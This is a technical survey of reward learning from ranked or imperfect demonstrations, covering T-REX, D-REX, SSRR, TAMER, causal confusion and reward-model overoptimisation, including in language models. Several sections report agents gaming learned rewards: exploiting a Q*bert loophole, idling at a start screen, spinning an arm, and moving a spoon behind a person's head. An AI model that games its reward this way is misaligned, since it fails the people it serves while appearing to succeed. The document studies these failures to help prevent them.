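For human demonstrations, Brown and colleagues used twelve novice attempts at each of five games from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public collection of human play. T-REX beat the best novice on Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It lost on Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, both of which, like Hero, require finding a way through a maze. The true score still determined the ranking, so this experiment tests whether T-REX can learn from human play but not whether it can learn from human judgement.

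The crowd workers watched pairs of videos of the half-trained agents, with a short description of the game's aim, and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers took the majority of six answers for each pair and dropped ties and uncertain pairs, which left 54 to 59 comparisons per game. T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. According to the paper's appendix, the workers agreed with the true score on 58.6% to 88.1% of pairs. Brown and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on how well people can rank, because the workers had not made the attempts themselves and some may have clicked at random.

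The accuracy of the ranking does not by itself explain which games the agent did badly on. The Beam Rider ranking had 37% of its pairs wrong, yet the resulting agent scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. On Pong only 20% of the pairs were wrong, but the agent scored below both the best demonstration and the agent trained with the true ranking. Enduro had the least accurate ranking, and the agent scored almost nothing.

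In a more controlled test on Hopper, the researchers started from the correct order of the nine worst attempts and swapped neighbours at random, with nine training runs at each level of error. T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs, or roughly five of the 36, and deteriorated gradually beyond that. These swaps mostly misorder attempts of similar quality, which is a mild error. A ranker who consistently overrates some flashy but useless habit could do more harm with the same number of wrong pairs.

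None of these experiments had people both demonstrate and rank. A driver who makes a dozen clumsy deliveries and then ranks them, the situation that motivates the method, would face the difficulties of both experiments. But the driver would also know what they had been trying to do, which would be an advantage over the crowd workers.

### Doing without a ranker

Demonstrations can sometimes be ranked by when they were recorded, because a learner that improves with practice mostly does better in its later attempts. Brown and colleagues ranked the walking robots' attempts by when the PPO agent had made them, without using the score. T-REX again beat the best attempt in seven of eight sets, and on HalfCheetah the time-based ranking twice gave better results than the true ranking.

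The agent improved over time because it was training on the true reward, so the order of its demonstrations carried information about that reward even though T-REX had no access to it. The order of a person's demonstrations would be similarly informative if they were practising to get better at the task, unless they got tired, lost interest or started trying risky shortcuts.

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) needs neither a ranker nor a learner that improves. Brown and colleagues train a policy on a few unranked demonstrations by behavioural cloning. They then worsen the clone's play by making it take a random action with probability ε. For Atari, they recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, from 2% to 100%, and ranked the less noisy games higher. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

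The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play and that more noise makes play worse. A short calculation supports the second assumption. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β, the same in every state, and there are many actions to choose from. After adding noise, the probability of a wrong action is about

$$p = 1 - \beta(1 - \varepsilon)$$

With β = 0.9, the clone errs on 10% of its actions without noise, 55% when half its actions are random, and nearly all when every action is random. In the experiments, the average score did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

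The calculation fits a driver who makes random mistakes much better than one who wrongly believes that the last turn is a left. The clone will also turn left unless added noise makes it turn right, so D-REX would rank the correct ending below the wrong one. A person watching the same runs could give the top rank to the one that completed the delivery, however erratic the driving.

D-REX faced nine tasks with demonstrations from half-trained agents, ten per Atari game and a single one for each robot. Its scores, again the best of three training runs, appear below next to those of a deliberately crude rival, an agent that received one point for every time step it stayed in the game:

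| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the demonstrations won on average but the trained agent lost. Its results on Hopper varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL did better there. On Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In six of the seven Atari games its worst result was better than the demonstrator's worst, so the higher averages did not come from a few lucky high scores.

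The baseline that rewards only survival also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. An agent that survives for a long time scores well in those games, so beating a weak demonstrator at them requires little understanding of what the demonstrator wanted. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because an agent can survive indefinitely in both by doing nothing, and the survival baseline scored close to zero there.

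D-REX also had some human help on Atari. Without it, the agent sometimes learned to sit at the start screen and collect a tiny reward at every step. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this ranking relies on knowledge about the task, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

### What fewer comparisons cost

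Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had earlier combined demonstrations with comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, but they kept collecting comparisons throughout training. They first trained an agent to imitate an expert game tester. As the agent practised, they repeatedly updated the learned reward using new comparisons between 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program that read the true score made the comparisons.

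Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with 3,400 for the method Ibarz and colleagues used. The scores they quote for that method match the runs that used the full schedule of 6,800, so the correct figure is probably twice what they state. The saving in time is proportionally smaller than the saving in comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can label 750 pairs of their short clips an hour, so 6,800 would take about nine hours. Comparing two whole games takes longer, and the crowd experiment needed six answers for each of its 66 pairs, or nearly 400 in total.

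Ibarz and colleagues report surpassing their demonstrator in two of nine games, Pong and Enduro. Brown and colleagues, who compare against the best single demonstration, credit them with a third, Breakout, by 85 to 79. T-REX surpassed its demonstrators in seven of eight games, but those demonstrators were far worse. On Seaquest, T-REX scored 747, and the best demonstration it was given scored 600. Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 500 after learning from a tester whose best game scored 101,120.

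The two methods are closer if both agents are judged by their scores. Of the seven games they share, T-REX did better on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and the older method did better on the other four, including Hero, where it scored 35,000 and T-REX scored 0. T-REX beat the tester's average on only two games, Breakout (221 against 38) and Pong (−2 against −8). These comparisons are rough because the experiments differed in their details, but they suggest that an agent that outperforms a half-trained one often still scores far below a skilled person.

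The older method stayed close to its demonstrator partly because its training rule pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's actions above that of the alternatives. This helped in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent could hardly find any points by itself, but hurt on Enduro, where the demonstrator was relatively weak. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the rule during training, scores rose on Enduro and fell on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

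The extra comparisons also protected the agent from errors in the learned reward. In a separate test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. This is *overoptimisation*, in which further increases in a learned score leave the true score unchanged or lower it. When comparisons continued during training, the annotator could rank the behaviour lower as soon as the agent began to exploit a loophole, and the problem did not persist. T-REX always trains on a frozen reward, so no one can correct it during training.

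Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to make the comparisons instead of the program. Results were similar in most games, better on Beam Rider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes, which mattered little except on Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that the contractors' priorities differed from the game's scoring. On Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. On Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which don't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. A ranking can accurately reflect what a person wants and still lead to a low game score. Experiments that rank by the score itself avoid this problem.

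### Later methods and what they assume

T-REX requires demonstrations that differ enough to be worth ranking, and someone who can rank them. Much of the work published in 2025 and 2026 replaces one of these requirements with another assumption.

The smallest change is to ask people for grades, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, learn a reward from such grades using only their order, not the distances between them. On simulated robots, with both human and simulated ratings, their method matched or beat existing methods based on ratings or comparisons. Grading each attempt once takes less work than comparing every pair, but the person has to apply the same standard throughout.

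*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead starts from a declared limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and works out which rewards are compatible with it. For example, if a driver's deliveries fall at most 2 points short of the optimum, this limit rules out any reward under which they fall 5 points short. Comparisons between attempts narrow the set further. The remaining set shows how much uncertainty is left, but someone has to supply the limit, and one that is too strict could exclude the true reward.

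#### Skilled people with clumsy controls

Ranking helps less when every attempt is slow for the same reason. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, consider people who know how to do a task but must use a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. Their demonstrations reach the goal by a slow and roundabout path. Li and colleagues assume that progress towards the goal is what matters, and use each demonstration as a record of that progress.

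A state the demonstrator passed k steps before the goal gets the value $\delta^k$, where δ is a number slightly below 1. The reward for a move is the increase in this value. With δ = 0.9, a state ten steps from the goal is worth 0.35 and a state four steps away is worth 0.66. Earlier methods of this kind gave states outside the demonstrations a value near zero, which discouraged the robot from leaving the demonstrated path. Li and colleagues instead fill in the values along the robot's own attempts. If the robot gets from the ten-step state to the four-step state in two moves, through a state no demonstrator visited, that middle state counts as seven steps from the goal and is worth 0.48. The shortcut then earns the same total reward as the demonstrated path in fewer moves.

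In a simple grid world, the demonstrations followed two edges of the grid because the demonstrator could not move diagonally. The robot could, but only the new method found the diagonal path. When a real robot arm picked up an object, a cloned policy took 100 seconds and the new method took 12. A 2021 method that ranks attempts by added noise, as D-REX does, failed to learn a working policy from demonstrations of this kind. The new method improved on what the person could do with the joystick, but someone reaching out a hand might well be quicker than 12 seconds. The new method also needs a task with a definite end point, which T-REX does not.

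#### Many demonstrators of unknown skill

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people of varying skill, and nobody has recorded who is good. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator mixes actions from one good policy with actions from one poor policy, and that only the proportions differ. Their method needs no rankings because it trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action.

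A guess about who made a move carries information about the move's quality. Suppose two drivers contribute equal amounts of data, and one makes good moves 90% of the time and the other 10%. A good move then has a 90% chance of coming from the first driver, and a poor move has a 10% chance. Since the proportions are unknown in practice, the method alternates between estimating them and scoring the moves. The data would look the same if the good and poor labels were swapped, an ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would predict. Pan and colleagues resolved it by asking an expert about five moves, and found that a single question worked about as well.

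Pan and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots with six simulated demonstrators. In the harder version, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the good policy. On Ant, the demonstrations averaged a score of 1,816, the method reached 5,932, and the good policy itself scored 6,766. The method did not surpass the good policy in any test. It can outperform every one of its teachers, but only by recovering good actions already scattered through their demonstrations, whereas T-REX tries to go beyond anything in the data. The results also depend on the assumption that all demonstrators share the same good policy, which the simulated data satisfied by construction.

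#### Knowledge from outside the demonstrations

Exploration can partly substitute for a ranking. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* gives the agent bonuses for trying unfamiliar things and tests it on Beam Rider with noisy demonstrations. Even when a random action replaced the demonstrator's choice half the time, the agent scored 10,735, against 1,918 for the expert. Beam Rider is an easy game in which to outperform a demonstrator, though, since an agent rewarded only for surviving also did so in the D-REX experiments.

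Models trained on many images and texts can provide a general idea of what success looks like. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses demonstrations to adapt such a model to judge a robot's attempts. A real robot learning to put a lid on a pot succeeded about as often when trained with these judgements as when trained with a hand-written test of success. Without the adaptation, the model often counted failures as successes, and the robot learned a much weaker policy.

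The robot can also ask the person for more informative demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) measures how much each aspect of the task varies between demonstrations. If a person always keeps a cup upright but carries it at many different heights, the robot treats the cup's angle as understood and its height as uncertain. It then explains this uncertainty in words and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward better than asking at random. But a habitual mistake varies as little as a firm preference, so the robot has no reason to ask about the height if someone carries the cup too high every time.

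## When a reward learned from rankings can be trusted beyond the examples

T-REX and D-REX beat most of the demonstrations they learned from, but a few of their agents failed completely. On a task without a hidden score, nobody would know whether an agent would succeed or fail until it acted. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that the learner is guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if a certain condition holds.

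### A condition that guarantees improvement

The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat{R}(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, in which the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be as complex as the output of a neural network's inner layers. The true reward $R^*$ differs from the learned one by some error ε(s) in each state. The learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

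$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(D \mid R^*) > \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the distance between the average demonstration and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the right, the policy error $\varepsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the two policies' discounted totals for any one feature. The other error term, $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty$, is the largest reward error in any state.

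The proof limits how far the learner can fall below the optimum. Under the learned reward, the returns of the optimal policy and the learner differ by at most $\varepsilon_\Phi$, because the weights add up to no more than 1. The learned reward may also underrate the optimal policy by up to $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty$ at each step and overrate the learner by as much. Over endless steps, the discount factors add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so these errors can widen the gap by at most $2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. If the demonstrator falls below the optimum by more than $\varepsilon_\Phi + 2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, the learner must therefore outperform the demonstrator.

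With γ = 0.9, the discount weights add up to 10. A reward error of 0.1 then contributes 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2, and a policy error of 0.5 brings the total to 2.5. The learner is certain to beat a demonstrator who falls 3 points short of the optimum, but it might lose to one who falls 2 points short. With γ = 0.99 and the same errors, the learner is certain to win only if the demonstrator falls more than 20.5 points short.

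If the errors in the learned reward stay the same, the condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse. But poor demonstrations will often lead to larger errors.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the original parcel example with γ = 0.9, a demonstrator who always takes the street falls 1.2 points short of the courtyard route. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.1 in each state, the errors can change the courtyard's return by at most 0.27 and the street's by at most 0.34, so a robot that plans with this reward still chooses the courtyard and beats the demonstrator. Its policy error is zero, yet the theorem requires a shortfall of more than 2, because it allows for attempts that never end, while these deliveries take three or four moves.

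Nobody can check the condition on a real task, because calculating the shortfall and the reward error requires the true reward, which is unknown when the reward has to be learned. The theorem is more useful for showing where the learned reward must be accurate. In the proof, reward errors have to be small only in states that the optimal policy or the learned policy visits. Unfortunately, training steers the agent toward the states with the highest learned reward, and the learned reward is often too high in those states.

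### What rankings rule out

Rankings reduce the reward error by ruling out candidate reward weights. If attempt B ranks above attempt A, and $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ are their feature totals, the weights must satisfy $w \cdot (\Phi_B - \Phi_A) > 0$. This constraint divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side.

Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves a larger space of possible rewards than knowing only the best policy, and it can leave a smaller one. For example, a reward that treats the street and a drive into the canal as equally bad can still make the courtyard the best route. If builders closed the courtyard, the robot would need a reward that distinguishes the street from the canal.

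Brown and colleagues also calculate how quickly comparisons narrow the set of possible rewards. If each comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that remain, k comparisons leave a fraction $1/2^k$ of them, and seven are enough to rule out more than 99%. The calculation assumes that the comparisons cut the space of rewards in random directions, which they concede is infeasible in practice. Comparisons between similar attempts rule out nearly the same rewards, so the 66 pairs T-REX gets from twelve recordings may leave many wrong rewards, even though the formula predicts almost none.

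### Parcels or distance

Suppose the robot now makes whole rounds, and the person ranks three of them by the number of parcels delivered:

| Run | Parcels | Distance | Return at 1 per parcel | Return at 0.1 per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 | 10 km | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 20 km | 2 | 2 |
| Best | 3 | 30 km | 3 | 3 |

Each run has the same return under both rewards, so the rewards have the same training loss, and further training on these runs cannot separate them. An agent that maximises the distance reward has no reason to stop at a door, and may drive all day without delivering anything. Testing on a similar fourth run would not reveal the problem, because both rewards rank a run with four parcels and 40 km highest.

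All three pairs impose the same constraint on the weights, $w_{\text{parcel}} + 10\,w_{\text{km}} > 0$. Even a reward that subtracts 1 for each parcel and adds 0.2 for each kilometre satisfies it.

More varied comparisons would help. Suppose the person also sees a round that delivers three parcels in 20 km and ranks it above the 30 km round. The weight on distance must then be negative, and the earlier constraint makes the weight on parcels positive. Adding more comparisons of the earlier kind would not have settled this.

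It is hard to know which comparison to add when a task has thousands of features and nobody has listed them. D-REX has an advantage here because it adds noise. A robot that steers at random still travels far but delivers few parcels, so distance would no longer rise with rank.

### Failures in games and on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX's learned rewards with the true score on attempts much better than any in the training set. The two matched well on the five games where T-REX most clearly learned to play: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The match was weaker on Pong, Hero and Q\*bert.

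On Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games. This looks like the distance problem. Every demonstration was a defeat, and a player who loses narrowly probably lasts longer than one who loses every point. Longer games would therefore have tended to be better ones among the examples, but a strong player also finishes quickly, so length is a poor guide to winning. D-REX failed at Pong as well.

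On Hero, T-REX scored almost nothing with either the true ranking or the crowd's, so bad rankings cannot be the main explanation. Brown and colleagues suggest that the causes were poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game, which involves blowing up walls and rescuing people. The network had learned something relevant, since it gave its lowest rating to a frame in which the player's character is killed by its own bomb. But an agent that avoids this by never using bombs can't get through the walls.

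T-REX fell far short of the best of its 40 attempts on Ant. The same reinforcement learning algorithm did well there with the true reward, so the problem was the reward T-REX had learned. T-REX's predicted returns followed the true ones less closely on Ant than on the other two robots.

Q\*bert is the exception, because the learned reward tracked the score poorly and the agent still far outscored the best demonstration. The player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its steps while an enemy called Coily gives chase, and the agent earned its score by repeatedly getting Coily to jump off the edge. The theorem can't explain this success, because its guarantee depends on an accurate reward. High scores also come easily on Q\*bert, where even the agent rewarded only for surviving did well. Brown and colleagues leave the game out when they report that D-REX beat the best Atari demonstrations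 by 39% on average.

Whether the Q\*bert agent served the demonstrator's intention better depends on what that intention was. The demonstrator was a program being trained to raise the score, and by that standard the agent did forty times better. A person who enjoyed completing pyramids might rank the agent's play below the best demonstration. To find out, we would need that person to watch the new behaviour and rank it. Until someone does, we can tell little from the higher score about whether T-REX learned the aim of the game.

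### Accurate predictions and failed policies

Twelve recordings are not much data, so more comparisons might fix these failures. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), including Daniel Brown, the lead author of the T-REX paper, tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They trained each reward network on 52,326 comparisons that a program had made using the true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

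| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45 and 3 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 17 and 10 |

The last column gives the score of the agent trained on the learned reward, then the score of the agent trained on the true reward. On every task, the worse agent earned more of the learned reward. The agents therefore did maximise the reward they were given, and poor reinforcement learning did not cause the worse scores.

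Tien and colleagues attribute the failures to *causal confusion*, in which a network relies on something that accompanies success without causing it. The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning moved the joints far faster than in any of the examples, so even with its small weight, speed counted for more than reaching the target.

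In the feeding task, most attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so it scored positions past the mouth higher than the mouth itself. As a result, the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon, which the robot needs to know. When the researchers hid the food from the reward network, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

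Errors in the comparisons also did more harm than would be expected from the accuracy figures. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to maximise. A better check is to compare the trained agent's behaviour with known good behaviour, as the last column of the table does.

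Even a correct reward would not rule out every error of this kind. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Reinforcement learning agents can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. An agent that has learned this will go the wrong way on new levels where the coin is elsewhere, even if the reward would be correct on those levels.

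*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tries to separate causes from things that accompany them by collecting a reason with each comparison and training the reward to follow it. In the parcel example, "this one, because it delivered more parcels" would be enough to identify the cause. The method significantly reduced causal confusion compared with the best existing methods, but it loses one advantage of ranking because the person now has to explain each choice.

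*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses the same problem in chatbot reward models, which can reward an answer's length or style instead of its quality. It divides what the network extracts from an answer into factors that should affect the reward and those that should not, and filters out the latter.

### When noise does the ranking

No person in D-REX can give reasons for the rankings, which depend on the assumption that more noise means worse play. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) accept this assumption but argue that D-REX wastes information by keeping only the order of the noise levels. They prove that with three attempts, the training loss is lowest when the middle attempt's learned return is halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and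 100% therefore lead to the same learned returns as 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise hardly affects play.

Chen and colleagues measured how noise affects performance by adding it to trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. As noise increased, performance fell along an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness depended on the task. On average, the curve explained 99.6% of the variation, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption.

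Their own method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations. It then uses the rough reward to score noisy attempts, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and trains a final reward to reproduce the curve. The table shows the correlation of each learned reward with the true one, and the scores of the agents trained on them:

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX correlation | SSRR correlation | D-REX agent | SSRR agent |
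|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | −0.02 | 0.94 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers trained the agent on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. A user without the true reward could not make that choice, so the agents' scores are higher than such a user could expect.

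The methods also differ in how they generate attempts. D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy, while SSRR adds it to a policy that has practised with noise. When Chen and colleagues gave D-REX the attempts SSRR used, its correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88. SSRR's fell to −0.05 when it used attempts from the cloned policy. On Hopper, the quality of the attempts therefore mattered much more than the curve. On Ant, however, SSRR's attempts lowered D-REX's correlation to 0.20.

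*Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) describes a later re-examination of SSRR. It found that SSRR surpassed its demonstrations mainly because it treated noisier behavior as worse, not because of the exact shape of the curve relating noise to performance. This supports the basic idea of D-REX but doesn't show that D-REX is reliable on any particular task.

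Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a table tennis stroke from five weak examples, which a person gave by guiding the arm by hand. The robot succeeded on 75% of its attempts. In ten successful strokes, it returned the ball 32% faster on average than in the examples.

### How far to optimise

A learned reward that is a good guide to slightly better behaviour may still be a bad guide to extreme behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where a learned reward stops being a good guide for language models. This would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true ones. They used it to make 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those comparisons,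 and then optimised a language model against each of the smaller models.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the learned reward picks one. To measure how much the behaviour had changed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new policy gives the same answers as the original with the same probabilities, and grows as they diverge. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score followed

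$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α reflects how well the learned reward works at first, and β how much its errors matter later. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would reach 1.25 at d = 2.5 and disappear at d = 5, although the learned reward would still be rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

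Random error in the learned reward can't explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer with a learned score 2 points higher is then truly better by 1 point on average, so choosing answers with higher learned scores still helps. A decline requires another kind of error, such as rewarding the arm for speed, that grows as the agent moves further from the examples.

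More comparisons and larger reward models both raised the peak true score and reduced the decline after it. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the reward sooner.

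*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the decline.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

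$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

If the amount of optimisation, K, is small, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused, but raising K far above ln M risks overoptimisation. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, M.

This result comes from a simple selection problem. Suppose the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is better than average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is average. This limit applies to every method that learns from the same comparisons.

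T-REX instead assumes that the value of one state reveals something about others, so that a ranking of slow deliveries can teach a robot to recognise a fast one. The upper limit therefore doesn't apply directly to T-REX. But Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments in which the reward models had to judge answers to new questions, and the gain still grew slowly.

In those experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them and measured the highest true score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 57.1% for M. Using ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the larger models when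 the comparisons contained no errors. If the gain were proportional to the square root of ln M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues used human judges, who could add systematic errors.

### Fresh comparisons and cautious agents

Collecting comparisons while the agent trains covers the behaviour on which the reward is most likely to be wrong, as in the earlier Atari work that combined demonstrations with continuing feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this approach on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they took the language model's latest answers to 1,000 instructions and had a larger reward model compare them. They then trained a new reward on the comparisons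 and optimised the language model against it.

Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, presumably because the old comparisons still train the new reward to penalise the faults in earlier behaviour. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's model, which often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

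When fresh comparisons are too expensive, the agent can stay close to behaviour that the examples cover. The usual method is to subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward, but the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Tien and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the training data, using a second network to detect unfamiliar behaviour. The robots learned to exploit that network too, and performed even worse.

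The designer can also train an *ensemble* of several rewards on the same comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a warning. T-REX averaged five networks for the walking robots, but this didn't prevent the failure on Ant. The parcel example shows how averaging can fail. Suppose one network has learned to give 1 point per parcel and another 0.1 points per kilometre. An empty drive of 100 km scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second, an average of 5. Delivering three parcels in 30 km scores 3 on both, so the empty drive gets the higher average.

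Wolf and colleagues also tried a more conservative rule that uses the lowest score any of the networks gives. The empty drive then scores 0 and the delivery round 3, so the robot delivers the parcels. But a better round, with three parcels in 15 km, scores only 1.5, because the network that rewards distance gives it a low score. The rule therefore prevents the robot from finding a shorter route as well as from driving around empty. If all the networks had learned to reward distance, using the lowest score would offer no protection against empty driving.

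Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the single best estimate of the reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant behaviour. That condition is hard to meet for an agent meant to surpass its examples, because the best behaviour is probably missing from them. In the parcel example, the person could add the missing comparison by watching the 15 km round once and ranking it above the 30 km one.

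## Learning a trainer's approval directly

In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a trainer marks the agent's actions as good or bad with a key press. The agent learns to predict these ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not learn a reward or search for behaviour that maximises one.

### From key presses to actions

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced the method with an agent that learned to play Tetris, and their 2009 paper extended it to faster tasks. The agent repeats the same steps for every action it takes. It describes each available action a in its state s by a list of features, f(s,a), and predicts the trainer's rating as a weighted sum of them:

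$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$$

It then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer responds with a rating h, such as +1 or −1, the agent corrects its weights in proportion to its error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[h - \hat{H}(s,a)]\,f(s,a)$$

The step size α determines how far each press moves the weights. The weights don't change when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped pressing because they are satisfied.

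Suppose the parcel robot has a separate feature for each move at the junction, all weights start at 0, and α is 0.2. The two predictions are equal, so the robot chooses at random and turns into the street. The trainer presses the key for bad, and the prediction for the street falls to −0.2. The prediction for the courtyard is still 0, so the robot turns into the courtyard next time. The trainer presses the key for good, and that prediction rises to 0.2. Both predictions are far from the trainer's ratings of −1 and +1, but the robot already behaves correctly. As Knox and Stone point out, the agent only has to rank the actions as the trainer would.

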